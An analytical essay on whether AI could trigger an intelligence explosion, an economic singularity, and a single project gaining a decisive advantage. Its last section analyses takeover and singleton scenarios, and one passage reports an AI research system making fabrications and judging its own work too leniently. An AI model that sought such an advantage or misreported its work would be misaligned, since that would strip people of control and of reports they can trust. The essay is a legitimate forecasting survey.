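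With equal weights and K and L both starting at 1, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32, if ρ is −0.2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* similarly calculates that, with this ρ, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. A thousand times as much labour would speed it up about tenfold. If ρ is −1, even unlimited labour only doubles the pace. Once effort is near its ceiling, extra AI researchers hardly help, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find, whatever r is. But a thirtyfold speed-up would bring two and a half years of progress each month before the slowdown, so anyone who relies on this bottleneck for reassurance has to argue for a strongly negative ρ.

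Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline version, the two replace each other easily. Another version accounts for the growing size of the leading models, which means that realistic experiments need more computing power. In that version, a shortage of either labour or computing power limits what the other can achieve. Which version is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

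The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit, which counts against a strongly negative ρ. But this doesn't show that researchers could have managed without experiments near the size of the leading models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most computing power to find and validate. If that holds in general, automated researchers limited to small experiments would find mostly the less valuable ideas. Better algorithms do reduce the computing power needed for a given experiment, as Eth and Davidson argue, but the experiments that matter may keep growing as models grow.

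### A faster fall in OpenAI's loss

Companies published much more evidence about AI research in 2026. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the disagreement over how to interpret such evidence. Some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop, while others see something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets. A spreadsheet makes an accountant faster once but doesn't design a better spreadsheet. Deciding between these views requires knowing whether AI is causing the progress and whether the speed-up grows with each generation of models.

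The most striking new figures concern pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, released figures for the company's models and argued that this measure is key to understanding progress in AI. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. The article also reports his view that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

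*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. This is surprising because scaling laws imply that each further drop should be harder to achieve.

Part of the contrast comes from how slow the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training. A forum commenter, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human ideas at once, using the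 computing power it had gathered in the meantime. If so, loss would fall steeply for a while without any help from AI systems doing research, then fall more slowly once the backlog was gone.

The measurement may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested the models on a fairly small sample of text from its own codebase, and it may not have corrected for a change in how newer models split text into pieces. Ord worries for reasons like these that the bend in the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

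Loss is also only loosely related to what a finished model can do. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply to OpenAI, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, a 2026 article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that two broad capability indexes don't show the break that appears in the loss figures. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use long outputs.

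Capability scores did speed up at other times. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. The best fit was two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models. The blogger nostalgebraist adds in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, with each company's progress following a roughly straight line before and after the change. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speed-up. Anthropic's may therefore be the same one-off gain from training models to reason, arriving a year later, rather than the result of AI-assisted research. Under a strong feedback loop, each company's line should keep bending upwards. The data don't show this, but they are too sparse and noisy to rule it out.

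### Agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported that by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of a human researcher, and researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments.

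These figures show that AI does a large share of the routine work, but they are much weaker evidence of how fast research is advancing. An agent's workday measures running time, and an agent can spend all day on a dead end. Even if an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, total labour would have risen only about fourfold. With computing power fixed, equal weights and ρ at −0.2, the formula above gives slightly less than a doubling of research effort. OpenAI's computing power was also growing, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra activity came from agents. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because of bottlenecks, and says that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

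OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and counts lines of code and experiments as outputs. For the feedback loop, though, these are intermediate steps, and the output that matters is better AI for a given amount of computing power. Udinmwen (2026) reports some of the results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and did well at checking on training runs, but they failed three-quarters of complex coding tasks in inference, the work of running trained models efficiently.

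Thorstad's arithmetic about bottlenecks applies here. If agents instantly did 46 per cent of a team's work, and people took as long as before over the remaining 54 per cent, the team would finish at most 1.85 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to take over 90 per cent of the work. Each step towards full automation therefore adds more speed than the last, and a modest speed-up today is compatible with a very large one later. But the use of agents could also climb for years while the hardest tenth of the work still limits the pace.

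### Asking the original researchers

That hardest part may be deciding what to investigate and knowing when an idea has failed. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and colleagues tested AI on this with a method they call shadow evaluation. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of an article by *Nature*'s publisher, describes the experiment. The team took two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave an AI system only the research question behind each. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to build a fault detector for a type of neural network. The system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing power per question to do the research and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

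One attempt scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1. The system was good at the engineering. It ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck, produced a respectable survey of earlier work and caught its own fabrications. But it settled on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its method failed. It reviewed its own work too leniently and narrowed its conclusions until they meant very little. It also left much of its time and computing power unused, so more of either would not have helped.

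A weak paper is less likely to pass this test than ordinary peer review. The Tokyo company Sakana AI had earlier submitted three AI-written papers to reviewers at a scientific meeting, and one scored high enough for acceptance. But reviewers are busy, while people who have just spent months on a question can see what an attempt at it has missed. Those people may also mark down a good approach because it differs from their own. The test also used only two papers and one system, built on a model that Anthropic has since surpassed. Some researchers think tighter controls on the system would fix several of the failures. The low grades are good evidence that this system could not run a self-sustaining loop in mid-2026, but weak evidence about systems a year or two later.

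Better data could narrow the disagreement. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) says that existing benchmarks focus on software engineering and may not reflect productivity in real companies. It recommends that AI developers track how researchers spend their time and how much of the budget goes on computing rather than staff, and run randomised trials to measure how much faster people work with AI. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Testing whether the improvements work at the largest scale, however, would cost as much as training a leading model.

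A company could test for a feedback loop by repeating these trials of AI-assisted and unassisted teams with each new generation of AI, while keeping the computing budget the same. If the assisted teams improved software efficiency by a larger percentage each year than the year before, the loop would be more than offsetting the growing difficulty of research. If their yearly percentage improvement stayed level while their lead over the unassisted teams kept growing, better AI would only be offsetting that difficulty.

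## Is an economic singularity a different forecast?

Even if such trials showed that AI research was speeding itself up, the economy might keep growing at its usual pace. Economists who write about a singularity mean a change in output, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces. World output has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks whether growth could reach 30 per cent a year, which he calls explosive. At that rate an economy would become almost fourteen times as large in ten years, compared with a third larger at 3 per cent.

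An economic singularity doesn't require a mind smarter than any person. Growth could become explosive if millions of mediocre machines did most jobs and built more machines, and thousands of competing companies could own them. A superintelligent system used only to prove theorems would barely affect economic output.

### Why the population curve failed

The first forecast of this kind was of the human population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* describes the hyperbola that von Foerster and his co-authors fitted in 1960, in which population is inversely proportional to the time left before 13 November 2026. A rough version of the curve divides 200 billion by the number of years left. This gives 1.6 billion people in 1900 and 3 billion in 1960, both about right. But it gives 7.4 billion in 2000, when there were 6.1 billion, and 29 billion in 2020, when there were 7.8 billion.

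The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for the curve in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same chance of inventing something and that everyone can use every invention, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that for most of history better technology made populations larger rather than richer, because they grew until food per person fell back to subsistence level. Under these assumptions, a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate, which makes its growth hyperbolic.

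Kremer tested the idea on a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa. His model predicts that the regions with the most people would advance fastest. By 1500, Eurasia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania, as the model predicts. This is suggestive, but there are only a few cases, and the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals.

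The mechanism stopped working when richer people began to have fewer children. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes how this change, called the demographic transition, broke the link from output to the number of workers in the late nineteenth century. Capital and technology could still build on each other, but without a matching rise in population they produced only steady growth. World population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s. Staying on the curve would have required 3.7 per cent by 2000 and 10 per cent by late 2016.

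AI could restore the link between output and the number of researchers, because a company can buy chips to run AI researchers without waiting for children to grow up. Hyperbolic growth could therefore return despite the failure of the 1960 forecast, but that failure shows that a curve can fit for centuries and then stop fitting because people change their behaviour.

Robin Hanson interprets the same history as a series of growth modes, each much faster than the last. He estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years when they farmed, and about every 15 years after they industrialized. Growth within each mode is exponential, so output never becomes infinite. If a new mode brought a speed-up as large as either of the last two, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But two earlier speed-ups are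 very little evidence about the size of a third, and they don't show what would cause it. A guest on the podcast Hear This Idea (2024) called it an open question whether explosive growth from AI would be a new growth mode or a continuation of the long acceleration.

### Nordhaus's tests

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) examines under what conditions better computers would make the whole economy accelerate. Nordhaus's answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is above 1, a 1 per cent fall in the price of computing relative to labour leads firms to increase their use of computing, relative to labour, by more than 1 per cent, so computing's share of their costs rises. If the elasticity is below 1, that share falls, and further improvements in computers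 eventually make hardly any difference to total output.

With an elasticity above 1, the economy depends more and more on information capital (computers, software and similar assets), which helps to produce more of itself. In one simulation, Nordhaus holds the workforce constant, makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years, even though the rate of innovation never changes, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out. By year 80, wages are growing by 200 per cent a year, although workers receive a vanishing share of total income.

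Nordhaus calls this growth unbounded, but output stays finite at every date. The growth rate rises exponentially in the long run, so output follows a double exponential, like knowledge in Kurzweil's equations. For practical purposes, Nordhaus dates the singularity to when output growth passes 20 per cent a year. He then looks for six signs of its approach in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
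|---|---|
| The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | It was close to 1, and the data could not show which side it was on |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | It had risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| The capital stock grows ever faster relative to output | It had fallen slowly relative to output since 1960 |
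| Information capital becomes a larger part of the capital stock | Its share had risen, but slowly |
| Productivity surges outside the information industries, in case official figures miss their gains | There was no broad surge |

Of the signs Nordhaus examined, only capital's share of income and information capital were positive, both only weakly. In the simulation, growth passes 20 per cent a year when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. At the pace since 2000, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity "is not near". According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum summary of the version published in 2021, he also looked for faster wage growth and rapidly falling prices for capital goods, but found that wage growth was slowing and that prices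 for capital other than computers were falling only slowly.

The productivity test looks less clearly negative now than in 2017, but it is still far from positive. American labour productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by an average of 1.6 per cent afterwards, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025). Growth then picked up, and one expert thinks the gains from AI have started to arrive (Ma, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, 2026). But Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on productivity appears small so far and attribute the recent pickup mainly to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Nordhaus also warned that productivity could speed up for reasons unrelated to a singularity.

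Nordhaus's estimate of more than a century may be much too long, because he extended the trend from 1960 to 2012 and information capital is now growing much faster. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the projected expansion of American data centres would require investment averaging 3.6 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share of the economy than the country's railway or electrification booms. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical site.

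The same spending could also raise the ratio of capital to output. But the ratio would rise even if companies filled their data centres with chips nobody needed, because the capital stock would grow while output did not. These signs are good evidence of an approaching singularity only if productivity is also accelerating.

A more basic problem is that the elasticity of substitution reflects what machines could do in the past. If AI learns to do work that only people could do before, labour and capital become easier to substitute. Nordhaus's tests are therefore better at detecting a singularity that has begun than at ruling out one that would begin once AI could do most jobs.

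### One task that machines cannot do

The best-known argument against explosive output is the bottleneck argument, which Thorstad borrowed for AI research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply it to the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019).

In a hypothetical clinic with 100 workers, each treatment takes three hours of diagnosis and one hour of nursing. Software makes diagnosis faster, but nobody can automate nursing, so workers move from diagnosis to nursing.

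| Speed of diagnosis | Treatments per hour | Workers doing diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75% |
| 10 | 77 | 23% |
| 100 | 97 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 99.7 | 0.3% |
| Unlimited | 100 | 0% |

Diagnosis was three-quarters of the work, but automating it completely only quadruples output. After that, output grows only as fast as nursing improves, so if nurses become 1 per cent more productive each year, the clinic treats 1 per cent more patients. The thousandfold improvement in diagnosis hardly affects growth by then, because diagnosis accounts for almost none of the clinic's costs. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take a rising share of spending.

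Real economies are more flexible, since patients might accept less nursing if diagnosis were nearly free. But as long as the elasticity between the two is below 1, there is still a ceiling, though a higher one. Nordhaus found that American consumers spent a slightly falling share of their money on the goods whose prices fell fastest, which suggests that this elasticity was below 1. The effect slowed growth in total consumption by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

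The ceiling limits the total gain but not how fast it arrives. If the clinic automated diagnosis over ten years, its output would grow by an average of 15 per cent a year. An economy with similar bottlenecks could grow fast for a decade and then return to slow growth. It could also keep growing fast if machines learned to do the remaining tasks before the gains from the earlier ones ran out.

### Two feedback loops

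Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, ask how much automation would make growth explosive. Their model, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, contains two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research helps the others. For example, better chips let AI developers run more experiments, and better AI helps engineers design chips. In the economic loop, automation raises output, and people invest part of the extra output in more computing power, which does more work and research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

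A simplified version with one product and one kind of research shows how the loops add up. Suppose that workers receive 60 per cent of income and the owners of machines 40 per cent. In a standard model, doubling the number of machines then raises output by 0.4 doublings. If machines take over a share f of workers' tasks, in both production and research, doubling their number directly raises output by 0.4 + 0.6f doublings. It also raises research effort by f doublings, and each of these eventually brings r doublings of productivity. Growth is explosive if

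0.4 + 0.6f + rf > 1

because each doubling of the machines then raises output enough to pay for more than one further doubling. If research brings no gains, so that r is 0, the total can't exceed 1 even when machines do everything, and growth is at most exponential. If r is 1, machines have to take over more than 37.5 per cent of the tasks. If r is 4, they need only about 13 per cent.

The full model has separate research sectors with different returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, the same economists report that growth becomes explosive once AI automates 13 per cent of tasks in every sector. The threshold is low partly because research on computer hardware has had unusually high returns, which is consistent with the semiconductor figures in the last section. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating a task in hardware research contributes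 about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods.

Growth also rises steeply before the threshold. Automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate, because each gain produces further gains. If each gain produces another 0.4 times as large, an initial gain of 1 leads to a total of 1.67. The total is 3.33 if the fraction is 0.7, and 10 if it is 0.9.

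If feedback is only just above the threshold, output may take many decades to reach infinity, as in the simpler growth equation. In a faster example, which leaves out bottlenecks, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

The model behind the 13 per cent threshold leaves them out too. It sets the elasticity between tasks at exactly 1, which rules out economies like the clinic because enough machine work can always make up for a shortage of human work. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that machines have historically taken over about 2 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. That adds up to about 13 per cent every seven years, yet growth has not exploded.

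The comparison is rough. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" because they made it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. Earlier machines also contributed much less to research, and people kept inventing new tasks for themselves. But the comparison is a good reason not to infer an imminent explosion from the share of tasks that AI can already do.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but they show that growth can still be explosive if new tasks are automated fast enough. In the clinic example, robots would have to learn nursing before faster diagnosis stopped helping. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how quickly AI can remove bottlenecks.

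### Learning from the work itself

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, describe a process that could keep removing bottlenecks. In their model, doing a task produces data that make machines better at it, so workers in effect train their own replacements. Firms use machines wherever they are cheaper than people, so as machines improve, they do more of the work and generate more data. The process doesn't require AI that redesigns itself or one AI that is good at everything. Separate companies could run it with separate machines.

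When owners can also invest in more machines, output reaches infinity in finite time. This happens even if machines learn much less from each additional piece of data and wear out quickly, and even if doing more of one task can't easily make up for a shortage of another. In Nordhaus's model, output explodes only if capital and labour can easily replace each other from the start, whereas in this model they become easy to substitute as automation spreads.

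The result depends on some strong assumptions. One is that machines and people are perfect substitutes within every task, so a productive enough machine can always replace a person. Another is that data never lose their value, although a record of how an office worked ten years ago may teach a machine little about the office today. The list of tasks is also assumed to be fixed, so people can't stay ahead of automation by inventing new ones. Nordhaus's examples of what AI would have to take over include reading bedtime stories to children and selecting presidential candidates. People may want other people to do these things however capable machines become, and the theorem would not hold if such tasks were essential and stayed human.

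Investment also matters a great deal. With a fixed stock of machines, automation may be fast at first but always slows eventually. The share of tasks that people do falls as a power of time. For example, if it fell in inverse proportion to time and was 10 per cent after ten years, it would be 5 per cent after twenty years and 1 per cent after a hundred. People keep doing some tasks that machines could do because computing power is too expensive.

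A forecast of explosive growth doesn't determine what happens to wages, which differ greatly between the two models. In Nordhaus's model, workers become enormously rich because people remain useful alongside an ever larger supply of capital. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, machines take over workers' tasks, and wages eventually stagnate while output explodes.

### What output shows so far

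AI has already affected output, but mostly through spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the effect of the data-centre boom on the American economy. The construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because the country imports most of the equipment. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain is about 0.6 per cent, or less than four months' growth at 2 per cent a year.

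These effects come from demand, as companies buy equipment and shareholders spend some of their gains. They could reverse if investors lost confidence. An economic singularity would have to come from supply, meaning that the economy could produce far more with the people and resources it has. The simulation leaves out such gains. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

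Most forecasters, including those who predict an explosion, would expect small effects now. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth takes decades to become dramatic, and in the model by Davidson and colleagues, it rises steeply only as automation nears the threshold. Current output is strong evidence that an economic singularity has not begun, but weak evidence about whether one will begin in the 2030s.

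Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect slower change for a different reason. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital that buys a better diagnostic system, for example, may still have to retrain staff, change procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, which fits this view, although adoption is growing fast.

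Slow institutions would delay the economic loop more than the technological one. An AI company can give its own researchers a new system within days, while hospitals, courts and building firms may take years to reorganise around it. AI research could therefore accelerate sharply for some time before national statistics showed much change, so GDP would be a poor early warning of an intelligence explosion.

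## Does explosive growth lead to one system taking over?

If AI research sped up while the rest of the economy carried on as usual, the company or government running it might pull far ahead of everyone else. Many accounts of the singularity end there, with one system, or whoever owns it, in control of the world. But fast growth alone doesn't imply control. For one to lead to the other, all of the following have to be true:

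1. AI improves very quickly.
2. The leader's advantage over its rivals widens as AI improves.
3. Rivals can't copy the leader's gains or buy them.
4. Greater capability gives the leader power over armies, governments and resources.
5. The leader is willing to use that power.

Someone could be fairly confident of each step and still doubt the conclusion. If each of the five steps had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be only about a third.

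### Decisive advantages and singletons

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for "complete world domination", whether or not the project pursues it.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy, and it controls major matters such as taxation and the division of territory. A system can therefore lead its rivals without being a singleton. Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and first used it for a world order in informal remarks in 2002.

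The agency need not be a machine or an organisation. A world dictatorship could be a singleton, and so could a democratic world republic whose citizens pursue different aims. Bostrom even counts a moral code, if enough people enforce it on one another to coordinate the whole world. A government of the entire Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom thought that intelligent life from Earth would probably form a singleton eventually, partly because human societies have grown from bands into city-states, nations and international bodies. This is a much weaker prediction than that an AI will seize power.

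The United States may have had a decisive advantage between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had nuclear weapons, but it did not become a singleton. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both favoured launching or threatening a first strike to preserve the monopoly. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin rejected it. If he had accepted and the agency had grown strong enough, a singleton might have formed by treaty, without an intelligence explosion.

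### What a head start is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, three months apart, and neither learns from the other. Whatever the curve, the follower reaches the leader's present level three months from now. But the amount of progress that fits into those three months depends on the curve.

If capability doubles every six months, the leader is always 1.41 times as capable as the follower. If growth is hyperbolic, capability can be inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite. Let that happen at month 18 for the leader and month 21 for the follower. At month t, the ratio between them is

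(21 − t) / (18 − t)

| Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's | Month 0 | Month 12 | Month 17 | Month 17.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth, doubling every six months | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Hyperbolic growth, infinite at month 18 | 1.17 | 1.5 | 4 | 31 |

In the hyperbolic case, the follower makes no mistakes and never falls more than three months behind, yet its relative position gets far worse. Bostrom compares this to two cyclists climbing a steep hill. The gap between them grows when the leader passes the top and starts to speed down the other side. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the same effect as a reason self-improving AI would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

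A lead can be decisive even if it is shorter than the takeoff. In Bostrom's example, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then has a superintelligence three months before its rival's AI reaches the nine-month point.

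However, the gap widens mostly at the very end. The ratio reaches 31 only if the formula holds until three days before the leader's capability would become infinite, and a minimum generation time would probably make it fail sooner. Suppose capability can double at most once a month. The leader reaches that limit in the seventeenth month, when it is about three times as capable as the follower, and grows exponentially from then on. The ratio rises to 8 by the time the follower reaches the limit too, and then stays there. With a limit of one doubling a week, it would settle at about 8,000. A speed limit therefore keeps the lead finite, but the lead could still be decisive if the limit is high enough.

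If capability also has a ceiling, the follower reaches it three months after the leader, and the ratio of their capabilities returns to about 1. The leader would then have only a short time to make its advantage permanent.

### Copying and shared suppliers

Real projects learn from one another by reading published papers, hiring each other's staff or stealing secrets. If the follower can copy everything the leader does with a delay of one month, its three-month disadvantage shrinks to one month, and the ratio at month 17.9 falls from 31 to 11. With a constant delay, the ratio still grows, but more slowly. To keep the ratio at 1.5, the follower would have to copy within three months at month 12, within two weeks at month 17, and within a day and a half at month 17.9.

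Bostrom looked at how long rivals took to catch up in six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important. The gap between the first country and the second ranged from one month, for putting a person into space, to 60 months, for missiles with several separately aimed warheads. The Soviet Union got the atomic bomb 49 months after the United States, despite having spies in the American project. Gaps of this size would be decisive if AI went from human level to superintelligence in a few weeks, but much less important if the process took decades.

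An AI model may be easier to steal than a bomb, because a thief who copies its files has a working product, not just instructions for building one. In an interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, one speaker recalled security staff at AI companies saying that the Chinese Communist Party had probably already penetrated their systems and could take whatever it really wanted. This account is second-hand, but security staff have little reason to exaggerate their own failure. The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model, and could fall behind again as soon as the leader improved it.

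Bostrom also warns that copying may get harder as the gap grows, because a project that falls too far behind may not understand the leader's work or have the equipment to use it. The leader could also prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals.

Improvements from shared suppliers usually don't widen the leader's lead, because its rivals get them too. If better chips make every project's AI ten times as capable, and the leader's private discoveries add another 20 per cent, the leader's AI becomes twelve times as capable, but its capability relative to its rivals' grows by only 20 per cent. Most of an explosion could come from shared gains like these, in which case AI would improve very quickly without any project pulling far ahead. But if a supplier sells to only some projects, for example because a government bans exports, its improvements give those projects an advantage over the rest.

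The leader may also want to spread its advances, since it makes money by doing so. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that if companies develop general AI commercially, they will probably license copies for many uses, and that a slow takeoff would give competitors time to catch up. They therefore expect a slow takeoff to leave power divided among many groups.

### One project or a whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed more about whether the gains would stay within one project than about whether machines would transform the world.

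Yudkowsky thought that self-improving AI would differ from every earlier source of growth. People had improved their tools and knowledge, but their brains had stayed much the same. An AI that could redesign itself would also improve its ability to make further improvements. He also thought that a few deep insights into how minds work could matter more than a vast stock of knowledge. Human brains are fairly similar to chimpanzee brains, yet only humans built a civilisation, and they didn't have to trade with chimpanzees to do it. In the same way, one AI project might outgrow the rest of the world without needing much from it.

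Hanson preferred to start from theories that economists had tested on past growth. When farming and then industry sped up growth, no single group kept the gains for itself. He believed that intelligence depends mostly on knowing many things, which different people discover separately, so no single project was likely to produce most of the improvements.

Hanson also asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which planned to take over the world by using its tools to make better tools. He pointed out that something like this had already been tried. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, led a team that built computer tools in order to get better at building computer tools. The team's ideas shaped modern computing, but the team never came close to outgrowing the economy around it. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because the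 tools did only a small part of the work and the human brains that did the rest stayed the same.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about trade between AIs. Yudkowsky expected AIs with different designs to have trouble exchanging parts of their minds. Hanson answered that new technologies often start out in many incompatible styles, and that makers later settle on standards that let them share components.

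The race so far looks more like Hanson's version. Several companies have drawn on the same published research, and the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic get almost the same overall score on Epoch AI's index. But this is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his argument is about what happens once AI does most of the research. Until then, every company's progress depends largely on people, who change jobs, talk to one another and read the same papers.

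### Can slow growth still produce a winner?

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) made the best-known case for gradual and widespread acceleration. He predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. His "slow" takeoff would therefore include four years of growth averaging about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent now.

Christiano's main argument is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. He expects that before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, many companies will have very powerful ones, which will already have transformed the economy. A newcomer with a slightly better system would then face many strong competitors. He responded to the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting them for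 their ability to invent things, so human ancestors could improve suddenly when it began to favour that ability. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage.

The argument is less convincing if self-improvement has a sharp threshold. A nuclear reactor just below the critical point differs only slightly from one just above it, but the first can't sustain a chain reaction. Christiano would reply that people will already be using weaker AI to improve chips and software before any system can do all of that work alone, so the transition will be smoother than a reactor's.

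In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano had earlier defended an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, it would produce only a modest share of world output. This is a good argument against a takeover by a small team, but a weaker one against a company already spending $100 billion, which would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same size.

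In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage was plausible even if Christiano was right about gradual growth. He thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. He judged, for example, that the Germany of 1939 would have beaten the combined forces of 1910. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial era, a lead of between three years and about four months would give as much advantage as a thirty-year lead did then. Technology companies often have leads of that length, so he put the chance that one AI project could gain a decisive advantage above 30 per cent.

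Kokotajlo later found a serious mistake in this argument. Suppose a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo had assumed that a decisive lead is thirty years at the old pace and three years at the new one, which is 3,000 ideas in both cases. Speeding everyone up therefore doesn't turn an ordinary lead into a decisive one. The leader also has to build up its stock of secrets, which is hard if most of its progress comes from research that everyone can use.

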